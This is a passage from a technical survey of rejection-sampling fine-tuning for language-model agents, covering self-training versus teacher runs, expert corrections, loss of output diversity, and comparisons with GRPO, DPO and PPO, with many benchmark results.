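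The training experiments in *DataTrace* had the opposite result. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on generated diagnoses in which a model had inspected the evidence and ruled out false leads. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on new tasks rose from 22.8% to 34.1%, but the unsupported share of its correct diagnoses also rose, from 9.8% to 39.3%. Correct and supported diagnoses stayed at 21% of all attempts, so the entire gain came from unsupported answers. A second model, trained on tasks selected by a different rule, showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

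The researchers suggest that short, tidy demonstrations taught the model to answer decisively but not to repeat the investigation on unfamiliar faults. Preference training on pairs didn't fix this, but reinforcement learning that rewarded inspecting the evidence reduced the unsupported share in a separate test. The result shows that a training set in which every run is well conducted can still produce an agent that takes shortcuts. It doesn't contradict the gains from step filtering, since the demonstrations were synthetic and each test included only about 50 correct answers.

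### What step judgements cost

Whole-run tests need one check per run, whereas a step filter may need to judge every action. A web run can have 100 steps, each with a screenshot. To make grading cheaper, He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, StepRM, to imitate o4-mini's grades. StepRM worked about as well as o4-mini for a 32-billion-parameter agent, which had a success rate on the WebVoyager benchmark of 45.7% with StepRM and 45.4% with o4-mini. For a 7-billion-parameter agent, the rates were 35.4% with StepRM and 38.4% with o4-mini, both well above the 27.0% without step filtering.

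Wu and colleagues report that process scoring in ClawTrack adds about 21% to the agents' input tokens. *SWE-Prime* keeps a tenth of its runs and needs a language model to score steps only in those, but this leaves much less data to train on. Screening actions during the run takes more computation. With five candidates per step, a 20-step run takes 100 proposed actions and 20 calls to the judge, each with the history so far.

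For SRFT, labelling 5,000 failed runs cost $660, or about 13 cents each. Collecting another 5,000 successful runs instead would cost about $12,800, at SWE-Gym's figure of $1 per attempt and this collection's success rate of 39%. In *SERA*, doubling the number of runs added about 2.5 points, roughly twice what the masked failures added here. The comparison is crude because it combines three projects with different models and data, but it suggests that masked failures can give about half the benefit of new successes for a twentieth of the price.

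## Should a policy learn from its own runs or a stronger model's?

A filter can only choose among runs that a model has already produced. Developers can collect those runs from the policy they are training, which is called self-training, or from a stronger model, called a teacher.

A policy's own successful runs are easy for it to learn from because it already gives their actions a reasonable probability, and they cover situations it encounters. But they only show things the policy can already do some of the time. If it solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, developers need about 1,000 rollouts for each successful example.

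A teacher that solves the same task half the time supplies a successful example about every two attempts, perhaps using a method the policy would never have tried. But the teacher's runs may pass through situations the policy wouldn't reach on its own. A strong coding model often opens the right file first, so its runs rarely show what to do after opening three wrong ones. Training on a teacher's runs can also pass on its hidden traits.

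### Learning from a few successes

Self-training can help a policy solve tasks it has never solved before if its successes on easier tasks teach it the necessary skills. In one of the STaR experiments, Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to add two numbers by writing out each step. At first, it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. As it trained on its own correct solutions, it improved in stages, generally doing badly on sums of one length until it did well on sums one digit shorter.

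The researchers sped this up by giving the model the correct answer as a hint when it got a problem wrong, then asking for reasoning that led there. If the new reasoning ended in the right answer, they added it to the training set without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided. With hints, one round of training raised accuracy on two-digit sums to 32%.

The team also tested STaR on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The scores are percentages.

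| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Trained to answer without reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

Hints helped more on CommonsenseQA than on GSM8K, probably because they added more data. They increased the share of CommonsenseQA training questions with a usable solution from 69.7% to 86.7%, while hinted solutions covered only 0.5% of the GSM8K training problems.

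A model given the answer as a hint can also produce reasoning that merely leads up to that answer. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that such hints led to many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, and they left them out of ReST-EM. *Re-ReST* (2024) adapts the idea to agents by having a second model, the reflector, revise weak attempts using feedback from the environment, such as test results. This outperformed plain self-training on several kinds of agent task, but it requires reliable feedback during training.

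### Many correct solutions, few different ones

Yuan and colleagues found that the number of distinct correct solutions matters more than the total number of correct solutions. They first trained LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, then sampled 100 solutions per question from each model and added the distinct correct ones to the training data. Solutions with the same equations in a different order counted as distinct.

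| | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with human solutions only | 35.9% | 43.0% | 54.6% |
| Accuracy with the model's own solutions added | 41.7% | 49.1% | 54.5% |
| Correct solutions per question | 53.3 | 62.5 | 88.7 |
| Distinct solutions per question | 5.25 | 5.26 | 2.78 |

The largest model produced more correct solutions than the others, but training on them didn't improve it. It had overfitted the training questions and kept repeating the same few calculations. Sampling with more randomness raised the number of distinct solutions to 4.77 per question, but the team didn't train on that set.

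Extra samples from one model had diminishing returns. Going from 50 to 100 samples per question raised LLaMA-7B's average number of distinct solutions per question from 3.94 to only 5.25, while combining the samples of four models gave 12.84. Training on solutions pooled from several models raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 49.3% and LLaMA-13B's to 52.1%. Some of the pooled solutions came from stronger models, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

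### Why later rounds add less

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied self-training to translation, using a reward model as the filter. Because sampling takes a lot of computation, ReST uses each batch several times. For example, it first trains on all translations that score above 0.7, then continues from that model with a cut-off of 0.8, then 0.9. Each subset is better but smaller than the last, so ReST lowers the learning rate to limit overfitting. The final model then generates the next batch.

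On a German-to-English test, the original supervised model had an average reward-model score of 70.9 out of 100. Training on one unfiltered batch of its own outputs raised the score only to 71.9, which fits the earlier algebra showing that such training doesn't push a model in any useful direction. Training on the same batch, filtered at four rising reward cut-offs, raised the score to 77.8, and a second batch with three more cut-offs raised it to 83.1.

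Human raters preferred the ReST models to the original but ranked them differently than the reward model did. They rated the model trained on one batch highest. The likely reason for the difference is over-optimisation, as Gulcehre and colleagues found that the reward model became less reliable as the policy moved away from its starting point.

ReST-EM checks answers and runs tests instead of using a learned reward model that the policy could exploit, but its gains also levelled off early. Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition maths problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 programming problems from APPS. They sampled 32 solutions to each maths problem and 64 to each programming problem, and kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem. On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round. On APPS, the second round made the model worse on new problems.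 Accuracy on the training problems kept rising on both datasets, so the researchers suspect overfitting, especially on the smaller APPS set.

Later rounds still helped somewhat on MATH, where the largest model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so new solutions from an improved model were slightly more useful than extra ones from the original.

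The team also compared restarting each round from the base model with continuing from the previous round's model, as ReST does. The two methods performed about equally well on APPS, but restarting did much better on HumanEval, a different programming test. Continuing may have let the model adapt too closely to the training problems.

When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-L on about 5,000 MATH questions with one solution each, it learned more from its own correct solutions than from human-written ones, perhaps because its own were closer to what it would normally write. But the smaller PaLM 2-S learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from its own, which they attribute to the larger model having solved more of the questions. A model may therefore learn more easily from data that resembles its own output, but a stronger model's data can make up for being less familiar by covering more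 tasks.

### Both sources on software issues

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (December 2024) tested training Qwen2.5-Coder agents on their own runs and on runs from stronger models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied 491 successful runs in OpenHands, a harness that lets the model choose its own commands.

| Harness and training runs | Student | Benchmark | Before | After |
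|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, 491 teacher runs | 32B | SWE-bench Verified | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| OpenHands, 491 teacher runs | 32B | SWE-bench Lite | 3.0% | 15.3% |
| OpenHands, 491 teacher and 868 own runs | 32B | SWE-bench Lite | 3.0% | 8.7% |
| MoatlessTools, own runs, two rounds | 32B | SWE-bench Lite | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| MoatlessTools, own runs, two rounds | 7B | SWE-bench Lite | 7.0% | 10.0% |

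Training on the teacher's runs clearly helped. To test self-training, the researchers had the improved 32B model attempt every SWE-Gym task six times, which yielded 868 successes, or about 6% of the attempts. They added these to the 491 teacher runs and trained the base model again. It performed much worse than when trained on the teacher runs alone, even though every added run had passed its tests.

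The researchers then switched to MoatlessTools, a harness that guides the model through a fixed workflow. The untrained model did better there, so self-training had more successful runs to learn from. The 32B model gained 0.7 points, which is two more issues solved out of 300. Its share of empty patches fell from 24.3% to 9.7%, so it had learned to finish with an edit, but rarely a correct one. Further rounds of training barely helped.

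The self-trained agent scored 19.7% and the teacher-trained agent scored 15.3% on the same benchmark. The untrained model had already scored 19.0% in MoatlessTools, so the difference comes from the harness and is weak evidence about the training data.

All of these scores are now far behind. The 9-billion-parameter model in *Dockerless* scored 59.6% on SWE-bench Verified even before that project fine-tuned it.

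Self-training worked better in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, where it nearly doubled a 72-billion-parameter model's score. The model's main problem had been badly formatted commands. It could already write valid ones, so filtering its runs and masking the bad commands could make it do so more consistently. Self-training is best suited to problems like this, where the model already has the skill it needs.

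### How small errors add up

Imitating a teacher has a different weakness, which grows with the length of the task. Suppose a student follows its teacher's path but makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. In the worst case, it has never seen how to recover, so every later step is wrong too. The expected number of wrong steps in a run of T steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big] \;\approx\; \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

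where the approximation holds if εT is small. With an error rate of 1%, a 40-step run has 7.2 wrong steps on average, and an 80-step run has 25.3. If the student could recover at once, the averages would be only 0.4 and 0.8. Real agents fall somewhere in between.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far two coding agents drifted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher whose runs they had been trained on. They had all three models attempt 10 tasks 50 times each, then compared embeddings of the students' and teacher's histories at each turn. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and kept rising afterward. The students' later turns were thus in situations their training data covered poorly.

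This may also help explain why the strongest teacher isn't always the best one, as in the OpenThoughts-Agent comparison. A teacher that works very differently from the student may lead it into less familiar situations.

### Letting an expert finish the run

DAgger (dataset aggregation) is a standard remedy from robotics. The student acts, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The student then trains on those labels. But with language-model agents, the harness never carries out the expert's suggestions, so a test suite can't check whether they would have solved the task.

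Lauffer and colleagues therefore let the expert take over partway, in what they call on-policy expert corrections:

1. The student starts the task.
2. At a random turn between 0 and 30, the expert takes over, with the student's history rewritten in the expert's own format. The expert gets no notice of the switch.
3. The expert finishes the run, which enters the training set only if the patch passes all the tests.
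4. The student trains only on the expert's turns. Its own turns remain in the history as context.

In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The expert then took over, found the bug, and wrote and tested a fix. A run by the expert alone would probably not have started so badly.

The main experiment used a 32-billion-parameter student that had already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also served as the expert. The researchers trained the student further on different sets of runs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

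| Further training data | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| Same 2,961 runs, without masking the student's turns | 31.8% |
| Same mix, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

With about 3,000 runs in each set, replacing a third of the expert runs with corrected ones added four points, or 20 issues. The team reports a relative improvement over ordinary imitation of 13% for this student and 14% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Each result comes from a single trained model, so luck may account for part of the gain, but a real effect is more likely because the two sizes improved by similar amounts.

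Differences in testing can change scores by as much as this effect. An earlier 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 5,016 full runs from the same expert, scored 36.4% in the team's tests but 40.2% in its developers' tests. The comparison within the team's experiments is therefore more informative than one with published scores.

Without masking, the larger student learned from its own unsuccessful search as well as the expert's solution, and nearly all of the benefit disappeared. A corrected run passes the tests because of the expert's work, so passing is not evidence that the student's own steps were good. Masking made no difference for the 7-billion-parameter student.

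Training only on the student's own passing runs severely reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's score, much as in SWE-Gym. Repetition may be one cause, because an agent can solve some easy tasks even after getting stuck in a loop, and the repeated actions then enter the training set. The team removed runs that repeated an identical action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. Only 3.6% of the larger student's corrected runs met these conditions, yet leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points. But the team applied the same filter to the student's own passing runs, so such loops can't fully explain why training on those runs reduced the score.

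The timing of the switch had no clear effect. With equal numbers of training runs, the score was 31.0% for switching before turn 7, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. These scores are too close to rank on 500 issues.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) supports the explanation behind these gains. Its experiments mixed teacher and student turns within a run and measured how much a 4-billion-parameter student differed from its teacher in situations the student reached on its own. Training on full teacher runs first cut the average KL divergence per token from 0.27 to 0.10, but the divergence rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With mixed runs, it stayed near 0.10. Longer training on teacher runs alone can therefore make a student less like its teacher in the situations it meets in use.

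### Losing variety over repeated rounds

Self-training can make an agent more reliable while reducing the variety of its behaviour. Researchers often check for this loss of variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single task where each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and a benchmark score is the average over its tasks. For example, the teacher-trained 32B agent in SWE-Gym solved 20.6% of issues with one attempt and 42.8% with 16.

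Suppose an agent alternates between two approaches, one suited to task A and the other to task B, and solves each task 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@8 is 94%. After training, it relies on the first approach and solves A 90% of the time but B only 2% of the time. Its pass@1 rises to 46%, but its pass@8 falls to 57%. The agent is now better in daily use, but it produces hardly any successful runs on B to train on in the next round.

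Perfect filtering would keep the relative proportions of a task's successful runs, but a finite sample does not. Let $s_i$ be the share of successes that use strategy i. The chance that two random successes use different strategies is $D = 1-\sum_i s_i^2$. If developers keep N successes at random and the new policy reproduces that sample exactly, the expected value in the next round is

$$D_{\text{next}} = \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)D$$

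because two draws from the sample pick the same run with probability 1/N. With a cap of 10 runs per task, about 73% of the original variety remains after three rounds. With a cap of two, only 12.5% remains. A real model also learns from other tasks, so it may lose variety more slowly, while a preference for short runs or sampling with little randomness could speed up the loss.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes the same mechanism and notes that exact self-imitation also gives no direction for improvement. Fixing either problem requires input from outside the loop. A verifier supplies the direction, but it can't restore a strategy that the policy no longer uses.

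### Measurements of the loss

The experimental evidence is mixed. Singh and colleagues found that models trained with ReST-EM had higher pass@k than the base model at every k they tested, although the advantage was usually largest at k = 1. They used few rounds and restarted each one from the base model, which may have limited the loss of variety. By contrast, *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites several studies in which pass@k indicated a large loss of variety during reinforcement learning, and even during supervised fine-tuning.

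*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a language model through the same three stages of training. Their outputs lost variety at different stages but ended with similar levels of it. The loss affected the meaning of the outputs rather than their wording, so counting distinct words would not have detected it. It was greatest on easy tasks with one dominant solution. In one version, reinforcement learning later restored about 5% of the lost variety.

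Board games are closer to agent tasks because they involve a sequence of decisions. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), supervised fine-tuning made a model's moves more accurate but often narrowed its choices more than the gain in accuracy required. This narrowing was especially strong when the model wrote out its reasoning before moving.

Very frequent rounds may be riskier. Lin (*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competitive programming using REINFORCE with a pass-or-fail reward, which is in effect RFT with new rollouts after every step. In one run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, although the tasks and the reward stayed the same. Lin attributes the collapse to the policy narrowing around brittle patterns that had earned rewards.

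*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the trained agent's pass@k stayed above the base model's as k increased, unlike in earlier findings on single-answer tasks. The agent was trained with reinforcement learning rather than repeated RFT, so the result shows that training needn't narrow the range of tasks an agent can solve, but not that filtering alone avoids that narrowing.

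### Ways to keep improving

Developers can preserve variety by keeping several different successes per task. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* tested this by training on several optimal moves for each position instead of one. The model played at a similar level and lost less variety, though it still lost some. Agent developers rarely know every good action, but they can choose accepted runs that differ in approach or come from different models, as Yuan and colleagues did for maths. For reinforcement learning, *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a modified reward meant to stop the policy from settling on a few solutions.

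Developers can also stop training before performance falls. Lin trained the 7-billion-parameter model in ten stages of up to 20 steps and carried the best checkpoint from each stage into the next. The model's final pass@1 averaged 22.2% across only three training runs (95% interval, 14.1% to 28.0%), compared with 11.8% for ordinary training. Penalties for moving away from the earlier parameters did not prevent performance from collapsing.

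Adding new tasks addresses the lack of useful examples more directly. *One to More, More to One* (2026) divides software tasks into three categories and trains a separate copy of the same model on each, without any outside teacher. Training alternates between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on the copy's existing successes. After each phase, the method retests which tasks the copy can solve. Before the next round of reinforcement learning, it adds some tasks that it initially left out, apparently because the original model always failed or always solved them. Tasks that the model could not solve before can then start to supply successful runs. Finally, the three trained copies serve as teachers for a single policy.

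## How does it compare with reinforcement learning and preference optimisation?

Reinforcement learning and preference optimisation learn from the failed runs that RFT discards, but they need fresher data, extra components or both. Projects such as EvolveSearch alternate RFT with reinforcement learning, so developers often have to decide when to switch as well as which method to use. On maths problems, where researchers have compared the methods directly, a refined version of RFT comes within a point of the best alternative. Researchers have made fewer direct comparisons on agents, where adding another method after RFT has raised scores by about 2 to 19 points.

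### What happens to a failed run

In the first section's example, a coding agent made eight attempts to fix a bug, and two passed. RFT trains on those two and discards the other six.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, trains on all eight. It gives each run an advantage, which measures how the run's reward compares with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

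Here $r_i$ is the run's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and $s$ is the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the probability of the run's actions, and a negative one lowers it. In the example, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares runs with that prediction. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) explains that GRPO can omit this network because it uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

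The two methods differ most on easy tasks. If seven of the eight runs pass, RFT trains on seven examples of something the agent already does well. GRPO gives those seven an advantage of only 0.38 each and the single failure −2.65. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing from the task under GRPO. If all eight fail, the agent learns nothing under either method.

Preference optimisation needs pairs. The two successes and six failures could form up to 12 pairs, each with a preferred run $\tau^+$ and a rejected run $\tau^-$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

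$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(\tau^+)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \beta\log\frac{P_\theta(\tau^-)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right)$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the policy before this training. The number β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The environment's own probabilities cancel, so only the agent's actions matter.

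The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. It can therefore fall while the successful run becomes less likely, as long as the failed run's probability falls by a larger factor. Suppose β is 0.1, the log-probability of the successful run drops by 5 and that of the failed run drops by 25. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, although the successful run is now about 150 times less likely. The RFT loss, by contrast, falls only when the accepted runs become more likely.

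### How fresh the runs must be

Lowering the probability of failed runs is risky when the runs are old, because the push away from them has no natural end. Each method deals with this in its own way:

| Method | Use of failed runs | When the agent must generate runs | Extra machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | None | Once, before training | None beyond a verifier |
| DPO | Rejected half of a pair | Once, before training | Reference probabilities |
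| GRPO | Lowers their probability | Throughout training | Live environments and groups of runs |
| PPO | Lowers their probability | Throughout training | The same, plus a network that predicts rewards |

DPO pushes less as the gap between the two runs grows. Ignoring the factor β, each pair's weight in the gradient is 0.5 at the start of training and has fallen to 0.12 in the example above. PPO and GRPO clip their updates, so they stop pushing a probability once it has moved too far from its value when the agent generated the run.

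To compare methods on stale data, Le Roux and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each training question in GSM8K, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on them with each method, without collecting more. Plain REINFORCE, with a reward of −1 for failures, improved at first and then collapsed. PPO made little progress because most of the solutions soon fell outside its clipping range. DPO did better, though not as well as TOPR, the team's own algorithm. Training on the successes alone was stable but scored substantially lower than TOPR.

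The same experiments suggest that giving failures most of the weight can improve accuracy. TOPR's accuracy was highest when successes had about 10–20% of the total weight and dropped markedly when they had more than 50%, whereas RFT gives successes all of the weight. In repeated rounds on GSM8K, keeping one success per problem and filling the rest of the batch with failures gave 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a uniform sample.

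### Agent Q on two websites

Putta and colleagues compared RFT with DPO on web agents and then combined DPO with a tree search. Their first test used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a particular product. They trained on 11,000 tasks and tested on 1,087 others. Their second test used the OpenTable bookings, which take about twice as many steps as WebShop's average of 6.8. The table shows success rates.

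| Method | WebShop | OpenTable |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6% | 18.6% |
| RFT | 31.3% | 67.2% |
| DPO on whole runs | 37.5% or 40.6% | 71.8% |
| DPO on steps, scored by final results only | – | 75.2% |
| Agent Q: DPO on steps, with a critic's rankings | 0.9 points above DPO | 81.7% |
| Starting model, with search at run time | 48.4% | – |
| RFT, with search at run time | – | 84.3% |
| Agent Q, with search at run time | 50.5% | 95.4% |

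The paper reports DPO's WebShop score as 37.5% in a figure caption but as 40.6%, 9.3 points above RFT, in the text. DPO clearly beats RFT with either score, since the standard error of a difference between two scores on this test is about two points. RFT's own gain of 2.7 points could be due to chance.

Whole-run DPO treats every action in a failed booking as worse than every action in a successful one. Agent Q instead compares actions taken from the same page:

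1. The policy proposes several actions, and a critic, which is a copy of the same base model, ranks them.
2. The search picks an action to try, favouring those that have worked well so far and those it has rarely tried.
3. The policy continues from there to the end of the task. The result, 1 or 0, updates the average success of every action along the way.
4. When the values of two actions on one page differ by more than a threshold, they become a pair for DPO.

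The value of an action is $Q = \alpha\tilde Q + (1-\alpha)\hat Q$, where $\tilde Q$ is its average success in the search and $\hat Q$ comes from the critic's ranking. On OpenTable, scoring actions by search results alone gave a success rate of 75.2%, and adding the critic raised it to 81.7%. On WebShop, the full method scored only 0.9 points higher than whole-run DPO. Putta's team attributes this small gain to WebShop's shorter tasks, where the final result is already a good indication of which actions helped.

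### Why RFT helped one agent far more

RFT gained 2.7 points on WebShop and 48.6 on OpenTable, where it accounts for 77% of the improvement from 18.6% to 81.7%. The starting models explain much of this difference. The WebShop model, xLAM, had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on WebShop demonstrations, so further imitation improved it little. Llama-3 70B had not been fine-tuned on OpenTable demonstrations but could already complete some bookings, and training on 600 successful runs was enough to make it succeed far more often.

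xLAM itself solved none of the OpenTable tasks, largely because it failed to follow the instructions for general web navigation. RFT on its own runs would have had nothing to imitate.

None of the outcome-based training fixed the agent's narrow search on WebShop. The DPO agent nearly always chose the best match on the first page of results and rarely looked at the next page. If successful runs mostly do the same, RFT has few examples of a wider search to copy. Letting the untrained model search through alternatives at run time raised its score to 48.4%, higher than either training method achieved and close to the human average of 50.0%.

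In the OpenTable experiments, DPO started from the RFT model, after RFT had already made the easy gains, so the results don't show that RFT is a better algorithm than DPO. A second round of RFT from the same model would have been a fairer comparison for DPO's extra 4.6 points, but that result isn't reported. GPT-4-V also supplied the training rewards and judged the final scores, so some of the improvement may come from matching its standards more closely.

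### Head-to-head tests on reasoning

Two papers support learning from failures in single-answer tasks. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared supervised, contrastive and reinforcement-learning methods. They argued for training on samples from the current policy and pushing the model away from bad answers. RFT can use samples from the current policy, but it lacks the push away from bad answers. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, reported an eight-fold gain in efficiency from also using incorrect solutions. Putta's team cited both papers as evidence that RFT tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning on text, particularly in reasoning.

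*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller gap. It compared the methods on competition maths, using two starting models and a pool of about 860,000 problems. In each iteration, its version of RFT, called RAFT, samples four answers to each of 1,024 problems, keeps the correct ones, and continues training the current model on them. The scores are averages over three maths benchmarks, with 16 answers per question.

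| Method | Uses wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | – |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ weights each token by how much its probability has changed since sampling, and clips that weight as PPO does. It still trains only on correct answers, yet it finished within 0.2 and 0.8 points of GRPO. Without clipping, the weighting did worse than plain RAFT. DPO came last among the trained models here, the reverse of its ranking on WebShop, so neither result supports ranking either RFT or DPO above the other in general.

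RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations. Its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, then settled low, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers helps mainly by keeping the model exploring. When they raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, the smaller model kept more entropy and did better late in training.

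The team then tested why GRPO outperformed REINFORCE. Here, REINFORCE gives correct answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. If all four answers to a problem are wrong, it makes all of them less likely without any better answer to move towards. Dropping those problems brought the largest improvement, while dividing rewards by their standard deviation made little difference. A version of REINFORCE that drops both the all-wrong and the all-correct problems matched GRPO, scoring 56.4 and 28.5. Much of GRPO's success in this experiment therefore comes from filtering out such problems.

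These results don't transfer directly to agents. RAFT samples 4,096 new answers in each iteration, so its data always comes from a nearly current version of the model, whereas most agent projects run one or two rounds of RFT. Agent runs are also longer, so training the model to make a whole failed run less likely penalises a larger number of sensible steps.

### Which method forgets less

Fine-tuning on one skill can damage others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured the average drop in performance on other tasks, including maths and two safety tests. Their two supervised methods kept only correct answers, so both are RFT in the sense used here. One took answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the other from the model's own first attempts.

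The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. A negative loss means that the other skills improved slightly.

| Trained on | RFT on a teacher's answers: gain | Loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

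Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, losing 5.6 to 29.2 points under RFT and at most 0.2 under GRPO. One round of RFT on the model's own answers also caused much more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then scored lower on the new task.

GRPO's use of failures isn't what protects the other skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated the two possible causes on science questions with four methods:

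| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers at every step | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed set of answers | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

The two methods in the top row kept old skills about equally well, and both forgot less than the two in the bottom row. As the earlier gradient comparison showed, REINFORCE with 1/0 rewards is RFT that collects new data after every step. Fresh data therefore protects old skills even when training discards every failure. In the team's wider comparison, GRPO had the same advantage over SFT on tool use and on a simulated robot that picks up a can.

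A developer doesn't have to collect new data at every step. Chen and colleagues also generated new correct answers only at the start of each pass through the data, and the model matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. Repeated RFT with small batches may therefore keep most of GRPO's advantage at a lower cost.

The reason is less settled. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting closely follows the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task. A curve based on this measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% with language models. They also proved that filtering a model's own outputs for success gives the distribution closest to the original among all those that always succeed, so RFT that matched this distribution exactly should forget very little. In practice, training repeatedly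 on one fixed batch may teach the model the particular wording of those runs, which moves it further from the original than the filter requires. Chen's team reports that the link between KL divergence and forgetting didn't always hold in its experiments.

Filtering can also help reduce forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the latest model answer a small set of prompts from earlier tasks, keeps the answers that score well, and mixes them into the next round of SFT. Replaying low-scoring answers did worse than ordinary replay, so generating answers with the latest model is not enough without filtering them.

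### RFT before reinforcement learning

GRPO needs groups that contain both successes and failures. With ten runs per task, a task with a 2% success rate produces such a group 18% of the time. Raising the success rate to 5% increases this to 40%. A short stage of RFT can therefore make later reinforcement learning more efficient. OpenThoughts-Agent's gains from reinforcement learning were much larger after supervised training than without it.

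*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* follows this order. About 9% of the starting model's runs passed, and RFT on those mainly taught it to write valid commands. The team then used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops groups with no learning signal and lets rare tokens gain probability faster. In each iteration, they sampled ten new runs per task and penalised runs with too many steps. In a second stage, they doubled the limits on turns and context length and removed tasks that the agent had solved at least two-thirds of the time or had never solved.

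| Stage | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | Solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| RFT | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 39.0% | 58.4% |

RFT contributed a third of the total gain and reinforcement learning the rest. The second column rose at every stage, so the agent was solving more of the issues as well as handling familiar ones more reliably. The last 3.3 points are less certain because the final model had twice as much context in the test as the model before it, and on two newer sets of issues its score changed by −1.5 and +0.5 points.

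The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can improve an agent a great deal after RFT, but not that the same gain required reinforcement learning. RFT used a single batch of runs, while reinforcement learning kept collecting new ones as the agent improved. Some of the gain may come from that extra data rather than from the use of failures.

### RFT between two stages of reinforcement learning

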